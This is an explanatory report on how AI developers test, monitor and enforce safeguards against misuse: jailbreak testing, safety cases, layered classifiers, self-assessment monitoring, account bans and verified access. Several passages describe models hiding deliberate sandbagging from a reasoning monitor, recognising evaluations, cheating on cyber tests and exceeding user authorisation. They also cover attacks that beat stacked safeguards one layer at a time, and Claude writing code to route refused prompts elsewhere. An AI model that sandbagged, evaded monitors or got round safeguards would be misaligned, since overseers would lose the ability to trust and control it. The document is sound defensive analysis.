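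The system card's account of Astra's safeguards also includes no jailbreak test by a government institute. UK AISI examined whether Astra misbehaves on its own and how easily its reasoning can be monitored. Without such a test, outsiders can't compare Astra's safeguards with those of its two predecessors, which UK AISI had broken.

### Anthropic's written safety argument

Test results do not by themselves show that a model is safe enough to release. Some developers therefore write a safety case, an argument that leads from the evidence to that conclusion. An early public example is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published when the company released Claude Opus 4. Its main argument runs as follows:

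1. The safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic takes this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, without having to block every path.
2. Someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon.
3. Such a person would therefore need a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers detailed and accurate.
4. These are hard to find. In the public challenge to Anthropic's classifiers, the four people who passed every question each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.
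5. If someone does find one, Anthropic will probably notice and fix it quickly. In an experiment on about 16,000 red-team prompts, it retrained the classifier on variations of the earlier attacks, and the success rate of the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%.
6. Publicly known universal jailbreaks will therefore be available only rarely, and the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic also considers six less likely routes, such as buying a secret jailbreak, abusing a trusted customer's access or stealing the model's weights.

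Writing the argument down lets readers challenge each step. Much of the argument depends on step 2. If a short conversation is enough to help an attacker, a jailbreak that works once may do serious harm, and Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker in that case. Step 4 relies on people's attacks on earlier classifiers, but Anthropic deployed smaller ones. The new version stopped 98.3% of the stored attacks from an earlier bounty, up from 93.1%, but nobody had adapted those attacks to it. The retraining in step 5 raised false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

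The argument also depends on the filters running. Anthropic wrote that a period without them would be worse than a public universal jailbreak, and that it expected such periods to be rare. Yet the eleven-month gap on its contractors' platforms began in the month it published the report, and red teaming the classifiers would not have revealed it.

Anthropic promised to reassess the argument at least once a year and to act within 30 days of learning about a change that seriously weakened it. Even so, the company itself wrote the standard, interpreted it and decided that it had complied. UK AISI has published an example safety case for misuse safeguards, which outsiders can compare with such arguments.

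### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has reported testing for one, so the time its experts needed is more informative than whether they succeeded.

| System | Subject | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| First of two leading systems, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Second system, released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
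| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cybersecurity | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

The experts used a publicly known weakness against the first system but had to invent a new attack for the second, which took about 40 times as long. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the difference to extra layers of safeguards and faster repairs, and expects that a novice would need far longer.

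*GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, published by The Decoder, is the source of the figure for GPT-5.5. OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards, but the institute could not verify the final version. According to the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, the institute then found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, and the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

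The later tests covered a different subject, so the table does not show that progress stopped in 2025. Biology is among the best-defended areas, partly because fewer harmless requests resemble the dangerous ones. Safeguards do not improve automatically as models become more capable. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes most of the difference between systems to the effort their developers put into defence.

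### Layers that fail together

To see how much defence in depth can help, suppose a model's refusals, its prompt filter and its output filter each miss 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If three safety layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they miss 0.1%. If 5% of attacks use a disguise that fools every layer, and the layers fail independently on the rest, each layer's overall miss rate can still be 10%, but the combined rate is about 5%, or 50 times as high. If all three layers miss exactly the same attacks, the combined rate is 10% and the extra layers catch no additional attacks.

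The evidence suggests that the failures of different safety layers partly overlap. When Sharma and colleagues replayed attacks on Anthropic's early classifiers, the output filter stopped about three quarters of those that had passed the prompt filter. Llama Guard 4's output filter added much less protection in Chang and colleagues' test, probably partly because the same model had already let the prompts through. Layers that work differently seem to do better together, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they combined a probe with a separate classifier. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason, but it has not published how much their failures overlap.

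Attackers can also get past independent layers by defeating them one at a time. FAR.AI researchers tested this in *STACK* (2025) on safeguards they had built themselves. Ordinary jailbreaks never succeeded on the most dangerous requests, but an attack that found a way past each layer separately and then combined the results succeeded on 71% of them.

If each of three safeguards took 1,000 guesses on average to beat, someone who could work on each separately would need about 3,000 guesses, while someone who had to beat all three at once, with no sign of which one failed, would need about a billion. Companies therefore have good reason to hide from ordinary users which safeguard blocked a request, though they may tell invited testers.

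### When the test ends and when the model notices it

Testing before release lasts for a fixed period, but attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. New jailbreaks may appear after release, and users may connect the model to tools that the testers did not have.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

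OpenAI tried to make its own test more realistic by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. Astra still showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Astra had about 57% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol even when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated, so recognition is less likely to explain the whole improvement. But this check only removes cases in which the model writes down its suspicion, and Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning much better than earlier models did.

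A model may refuse more carefully on compliance tests when it thinks someone is grading it. It may also deliberately do badly on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag a test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor had caught nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show that Astra can hide its abilities when told to, but they don't show that it does so unprompted. UK AISI had earlier searched more than 2,700 test transcripts from other models for signs of spontaneous sandbagging and found none.

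Capability scores can also be too high. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore need to check how a model reached its answers as well as count the correct ones.

### Testing duties in law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to document adversarial testing. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and to have independent outsiders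 evaluate it. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, summarise the results when they release a new leading model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is broadly similar. California does not require an outside test or set a pass mark, so a developer can comply even if no government institute tried to jailbreak its model, as long as it discloses this.

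## Monitoring deployed models for misuse

Once a model is in use, its developer can see what people actually ask for and can examine many requests together, which helps reveal misuse that isn't visible in any single request. Someone who asks Claude to click a button on a web page may be testing the page or committing click fraud, which makes advertisers pay for visits from fake customers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) uses this example to explain why Anthropic monitors more than single requests. A real-time filter would have to treat both users alike, because the difference only appears after many clicks.

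An attacker can also split up a task so that each part looks harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### From conversations to accounts

Anthropic finds such patterns by summarising single interactions and then summarising those summaries for each account, a method it calls hierarchical summarisation. It developed the method to monitor computer use, the feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer. One summary of a user opening and closing an advertisement isn't suspicious, but 4,000 in a day suggest click fraud. The method can also reveal harms that nobody had built a classifier for. Its weakness is that every summary omits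 details, and those lost at the first level can't be recovered at the second. Sumers and colleagues described the method as early research.

Anthropic clusters conversations by topic to learn how common a kind of use is, which doesn't require anyone to read individual chats. Its investigators also compare each account's activity with typical use and look for sudden spikes. A spike may only mean that a customer has launched a popular product, so the investigators check it against outside information, such as industry reports, and watch the forums where hackers trade methods.

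### Self-assessment

In October 2026 Anthropic described a cheaper way to review every conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude rate the conversation it has just had. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) adds details of how the ratings are used. The process has five steps:

1. Claude answers the user as usual.
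2. The system adds a short instruction, which the user doesn't see, asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and why it reached this assessment.
4. The system keeps the assessment out of the rest of the conversation, so it can't affect later answers.
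5. Each night the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team.

Self-assessment requires little extra computing because Claude has already processed the conversation. A separate classifier would have to process all of it again, along with its own rules. While a model writes an answer, the system stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache. Self-assessment reuses those results, so the model only has to process a short instruction and write a few tokens. 凤凰网 reports that this adds under 2% to computing, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate classifiers.

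Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. The training loss covered only the assessment, so Claude did not learn to imitate the harmful requests that came before it. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using a valid format, choosing the right verdict, category and subcategory, reporting correctly whether it had refused, and giving a priority score close to Mythos Preview's.

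On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Detection improved with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four sizes to 96% for the largest at the same false-positive rate. When Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing subject hardly fell. This suggests that Claude uses its general understanding of harm and has not just memorised categories.

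The 78% figure measures agreement with a stronger, more expensive classifier, not with human reviewers. The true detection rate could be higher or lower. A harmful conversation that both systems missed does not count as a miss, and where the stronger classifier was wrong, self-assessment was marked wrong for being right. A student model also tends to miss what its teacher misses, and comparing it with a similar model would not reveal those errors.

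O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that an attacker may have just fooled the same model that judges the exchange. A small separate classifier understands less, but the jailbreak that fooled Claude wasn't necessarily designed to fool it. Anthropic's own test of self-assessment as a real-time block partly supports the objection, since the block lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could see when they had triggered the block and rephrase the request. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where a flag gives the attacker no feedback, and keeps its other classifiers. One jailbreak could still defeat both the refusal and the review, and a model that deliberately deceived its user could also lie in its assessment.

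### Base rates and human review

Because misuse is rare, most flags from self-assessment are probably false, as with the prompt filters described earlier. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that 1 in 1,000 of a million conversations is harmful. If the stronger classifier's verdicts are correct, the rates for Fable 5 give these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 780 | 9,990 | 10,770 |
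| Not flagged | 220 | 989,010 | 989,230 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 780 of the 10,770 flags, about 7%, are correct. This share depends heavily on how common misuse is. It would be about 44% if 1 in 100 conversations were harmful, and less than 1% if 1 in 10,000 were.

A company that automatically punished users for every flag would act on nearly 13 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so people have to check the flags before the company takes serious action. At two minutes per flag, these checks would take about 360 hours per million conversations. Priority scores let reviewers start with the worst cases. If 50 of the 1,000 harmful conversations were high-priority, self-assessment would flag about 47 of them, but without a ranking they would be scattered among more than 10,000 other flags.

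Grouping the flags by account helps more. Suppose the million conversations come from 50,000 accounts with 20 each, and 200 of these accounts have five harmful conversations each. If reviewers open only accounts with at least three flags, and the errors are independent, they will find about 187 of the 200 abusive accounts and open about 50 innocent ones. Nearly 80% of the accounts they open will be abusive, although only 7% of the individual flags are correct. Anthropic's older statement *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes tracking violations by user and starting a review when a user's violations pass a threshold.

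In practice the errors are not independent, because a security tester may trigger the same false alarm many times a day, and the account will look worse each time. According to 凤凰网, an administrator can note in the assessment instruction that the tester has permission to look for flaws in a particular system. Claude then stops flagging work on that system but still flags attacks on anything else. Abusers can also avoid the threshold by spreading their requests over several accounts.

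### Misuse found in real traffic

Zhang and colleagues report that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. 凤凰网 describes one case in which self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer of Anthropic's developer service. Anthropic reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit that collects such reports. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to write scripts for a fraud in which the swindler wins a victim's trust before taking their money. Self-assessment also caught attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models, and cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised.

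Tests before release could hardly have found these cases, because a test can measure how often a model complies with a request for a fraudulent script, but not whether a gang is already using the answers to run a business. The findings also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

Larger investigations show how people combine many ordinary uses of a model. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, and the model did most of the work on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems for identifying dissidents and a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic argues that the speed and scale AI adds to every stage of a cyberattack are a greater risk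 than its ability to write new exploits, which many commentators focus on.

These cases prove that such misuse happens, but they are weak evidence of how often. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. Only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the Fable or Mythos models. That may be because those models had stronger safeguards, but they were also new, and the report can't include operations Anthropic failed to notice.

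### Images of child abuse

Companies that check uploads against databases of known child sexual abuse images usually use perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. A match is strong evidence, so this method produces few false flags, but it can't find new images. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that classifiers have become more important as people create new material, some of it with generative AI. ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI to release one such classifier.

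In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a tool that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse and gives a separate signal if the image may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped to train and evaluate it. Organisations can use the tool for free if OpenAI approves them and they have a way to review flagged images and report abuse to NCMEC. ROOST's program Coop provides both, so a small company doesn't have to build its own review system.

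Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also says that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first figure, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes each flag about 1.9 times (1/0.52) as likely to be correct. Neither figure gives the share of flags that are correct.

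Early users measured the tool's performance in different ways. At fal, a service for generating images and video, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The moderation firm SafetyKit found that the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The first two figures measure how often flags are correct or lead to action, while the third measures how much the tool finds, so they can't be used to compare its performance across the three companies.

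OpenAI described how it built and tested the classifier in a model card, which ROOST calls the first for a tool of this kind. The card reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and for some demographic groups, and OpenAI had not tested the tool on video. The card also warns that the share of flags that are correct can differ greatly between a test set and live traffic. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of abusive images and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others. Its flags would be right 99.9% of the time on a test set that is half abusive, but only about 8% of the time on a platform where 1 in 10,000 images is abusive.

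In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests, and ROOST has begun research on the accuracy of detection tools. Until results are available, a company that adopts the classifier has to test it on its own traffic. Wider use of the classifier may increase the number of reports to NCMEC even if the amount of abuse stays the same, because companies report what they detect.

### Retention and human readers

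Finding a pattern of misuse across several weeks requires records from those weeks. Many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic stores prompts and answers only to comply with the law or combat misuse, though it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. A policy that took effect on 9 June 2026 ended this arrangement for Anthropic's most capable models. Businesses that wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The change did not affect consumer accounts, since Anthropic already kept their conversations.

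Anthropic argued that it could not recognise sophisticated misuse without comparing requests. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because letting Anthropic store proprietary data would break privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that customers also demanded that only their own staff review their conversations.

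OpenAI announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing, in August. It looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, while the customer keeps zero data retention. At the time, OpenAI was testing it with early customers.

Anthropic offers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026. The customer pays to store prompts and answers in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse the conversations there and look for patterns across requests. When they find one, they create a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security team investigates. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations, and that Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on them. On Amazon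 Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring.

Wells Fargo's security chief welcomed this division of work in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, though he also said the bank had helped shape it. The design suits a bank that wants to know about dishonest employees and agents that exceed their instructions. It is less suited to a customer that is itself the abuser, because the customer's own staff receive the Safety Case. Anthropic also loses some ability to check its monitor, because its reviewers can't read a flagged conversation to see whether the flag was right.

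Ordinary users have no comparable option. 凤凰网 calls self-assessment secret surveillance because both the instruction and the verdict are hidden from the user. Anthropic has published the method, but users still can't tell when Claude has flagged a conversation. False positives add to the objection. In the base-rate example, if staff read every flagged conversation, more than nine in ten would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. Ranking flags and reviewing account summaries first therefore protects privacy as well as saving time. Lowering the false-positive rate would help innocent users more than a promise to read carefully.

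## Blocking accounts and verifying users

A flag from a monitoring system protects people only if the company acts on it. The company can change how the model answers, restrict or close the account, warn other companies or call the police. It can also make people prove who they are before they can use the model's riskiest abilities.

### From a flag to a ban

The mildest measures affect a single reply, and the harshest can affect the user's life outside the product.

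| Measure | What the company does | Cost to the user if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Tells the model to answer more carefully | A vaguer answer |
| Blocked reply | Withholds or cuts off the answer | One lost answer |
| Warning | Tells the user which rule they seem to have broken | Worry, and perhaps more caution than necessary |
| Loss of a feature | Turns off image generation, for example, but leaves text chat | One lost tool |
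| Suspension | Closes the account for a time or until someone reviews it | Interrupted work |
| Ban | Closes the account, and often others linked to it | Loss of the service unless an appeal succeeds |
| Referral | Passes information to the police or to other companies | A police visit, or bans elsewhere |

Companies don't always go through these steps in order. One upload of a known child abuse image can justify a ban and a report on the same day, while a rude prompt may lead to nothing more than a blocked reply. Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives three reasons for bans: repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account from a place Anthropic doesn't serve, and breaking the terms of service.

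Warning users gives honest ones a chance to stop, but it also lets dishonest ones know that the company has noticed them. Anthropic therefore tries to find and ban every account it can link to an organised group of dishonest users. It then builds detectors for the group's patterns, such as reused instructions or a shared server, and passes identifying details to other companies.

A banned user can appeal by logging in to the account and filling in a form. Anthropic's safeguards team then reviews the decision. People on consumer plans can still export their data after a ban.

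### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes totals for each half-year. They appeared first in *Platform Security* (2025), then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January 2026 and July 2026 editions. No AI Lockout, a user campaign against account lockouts, quotes the appeal figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
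|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse may not have risen as much. The total includes bans for harmful use, breaches of contract and use from unsupported countries, and Anthropic gives no breakdown. It also counts accounts rather than people, so a few operators who create accounts in bulk can add a great deal to it. In its September threat report, Anthropic describes one Chinese AI company that used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and another that used 5,380. By comparison, Anthropic based a study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts that it had banned over a year.

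The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of the bans, but the error rate could be higher because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. That is almost certainly too high, since someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal every ban, but the published figures don't allow a much narrower estimate.

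The totals also leave out warnings and suspensions, how long appeals take, and how many banned users came back. No AI Lockout says that an ordinary user's only recourse is "a form and silence", while a public post can sometimes get a company to review its decision.

### Three operations and their bans

Threat reports give more detail about what banned users were doing. The most revealing case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) involves a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The plan included negative comments about her, complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, and accusations that she had far-right sympathies.

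At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI searched for a hashtag named in the report and found it on several sites, alongside cartoons that its models did not seem to have made. The YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108.

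The user had also used ChatGPT to edit their reports on a much larger programme of harassment against Chinese dissidents. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own computers. The ban removed an editing tool that the programme could easily replace, and it left OpenAI unable to observe the programme any further.

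The second case comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). OpenAI banned two groups of accounts that probably originated in China and used VPNs (services that hide a user's location) to reach ChatGPT. One group posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. ChatGPT wrote comments and edited images for this group, but refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying. The other group wanted a system for watching what "key persons" posted online. ChatGPT gave it general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

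Most of the posts drew little or no response. OpenAI has an interest in this case because it depends on data centres and because fake accounts in a connected network had spread false claims about the company. It acknowledges that the operators were joining a legitimate debate. Exposing them does not settle whether data centres raise electricity bills.

The third case, from Anthropic's September report, began in May 2026, when a classifier stopped Claude from helping with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry. The researchers proposed to look for changes that would help the virus spread and evade immunity. Such research can contribute to vaccines, but the application listed a military research institute as the site, so Anthropic investigated. It traced the request to a platform that gave covert access to models to dozens of life scientists in countries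 that Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays that hid the users' location, and informed governments and other AI companies. It does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

### Returning and moving elsewhere

The operator of the virology platform returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. It also changed the software to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if Claude received a prompt it would refuse. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator presented it as a fix for over-refusal. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

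Others prepare for bans by using multiple accounts. Anthropic found one man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Banning an account is also less effective when the account doesn't belong to the abuser. One activist hacker attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, who were also victims. Cancelling a stolen key protects its owner, but the thief can look for another.

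Companies can make it harder for banned users to move to another service by sharing what they find. OpenAI told Anthropic about a group that had returned to its service after a ban, which led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. A lead from Meta, which had banned a Russian operation's Facebook pages, helped OpenAI find the same operation, which was aimed at African readers. Sharing works only among companies that cooperate, and the virology platform needed just one permissive model.

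Blocked users who move elsewhere can still end up with less help. A researcher who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical. This is the company's own judgement, but it fits what such models could do. If the estimate is right, safeguards can reduce harm even when users don't give up.

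No one knows how much harm bans prevent. To find out, a company would have to compare groups it banned with similar groups it detected and left alone, and no company is likely to do this. The published cases can't replace that comparison because the companies choose which ones to publish.

Even when a campaign fails after a ban, it is hard to tell whether the ban stopped it or it would have failed anyway. One example in OpenAI's February report supports the second explanation. A user linked to a Russian propaganda network generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. If a post's reach depends mainly on who posts it, taking away the tool used to write it may not change much, though it does make it harder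 to write thousands of posts in several languages.

### Open-weight models and finished tools

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no account to close. A hosting service that offers such a model can ban customers, but a banned customer can go to another host or download the model.

Open-weight models can also keep a project running after its developer is banned from a closed model. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks, and it can write a dossier on any phone number without a court order. It runs on the agency's own computers with local models, so the ban ended Claude's help with the software but did not affect the platform already in use.

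A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles had also built simulation tools that work offline. A ban stops only future help, so it is most effective when the company detects a project early.

### When to tell the police

Closing an account does not stop a user from hurting people offline. Companies have a settled procedure for child sexual abuse material, which is to report it to NCMEC. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them followed a match with a known image. Threats of violence are harder to handle because someone who writes about killing people may be planning an attack, writing a novel or having a breakdown.

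In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. The company banned the account after human review but did not tell the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the earlier ban, and OpenAI confirmed it. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported police confirmation that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack.

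OpenAI's rule at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", Seek Your Sounds reported. The company argued that reporting too readily can cause distress, for example when officers arrive unannounced at a young person's home. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that has publicly criticised OpenAI over the case, and its version of events relies on press reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, according to DW.

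In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had made its criteria for referring accounts more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without mentioning a target, method or time in the chat (O'Leary, 2026). Specialists in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, regular checks on the thresholds of its automated systems, and better detection of users who return after a ban.

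OpenAI made the last promise in response to another failure. Its system for recognising banned users had missed the attacker's second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

OpenAI made some of the changes before the attack, since O'Leary wrote that it had brought in the specialists "several months ago". She does not mention a review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have led the company to report this account before the attack, though nobody can say whether that would have prevented it.

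Looser criteria for reporting accounts to the police will catch more attackers but also send police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. In an invented example, a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the owners later attack someone. A strict rule refers 50 accounts to the police, including one of the five, while a loose rule refers 2,000, including four. The loose rule gives the police a chance to stop three more attacks but also produces 1,947 more reports about harmless people. Some of those people will be in a mental health crisis, and others may stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone, if they expect a report.

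Many people would accept that trade-off to prevent deaths, particularly if the first response is a careful enquiry and not an armed visit. The old rule was also poorly suited to its purpose, because it relied on users typing out their plans, which they don't necessarily do. But Tumbler Ridge is only one case, and it is being judged with hindsight. To judge the new rule, outsiders would need to know how many accounts OpenAI refers, what the police find, and how many users with similar conversations do nothing violent. OpenAI has promised to work on transparency about its reports to the police, which could reveal the number of referrals.

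### Verified access

Bans deal with people who have already misused a model. With verified access, a company instead keeps its safeguards strict for the public and loosens them for people it has checked. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme follows the principle that defenders should get advanced abilities widely, but "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI was extending the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

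The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels above ordinary use. The table follows the description on OpenAI's help page.

| | Ordinary use | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Businesses, with rare exceptions |
| Checks | Ordinary account | For individuals: age 18 or over, paid plan, identity check, hardware security key | Separate approval and stronger verification |
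| What it unlocks | Nothing extra | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |
| Typical work | Reviewing and repairing code | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Authorised attacks to test a system's defences |

A hardware security key is a small physical device that the user needs to sign in, so a stolen password is not enough. This protection matters more for a verified account than for an ordinary one, because a thief would also get the verified account's looser safeguards. Anthropic reports that criminals already try to reach restricted models through the companies that test or resell them. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success.

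Some safeguards remain after approval. Members must turn on the looser setting and may use it only on systems they own or have permission to test. They can't resell access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI requires another approval for GPT-6 Cyber, one of the specialised models, and accepts requests to it only from listed network addresses. Customers with zero data retention must use OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

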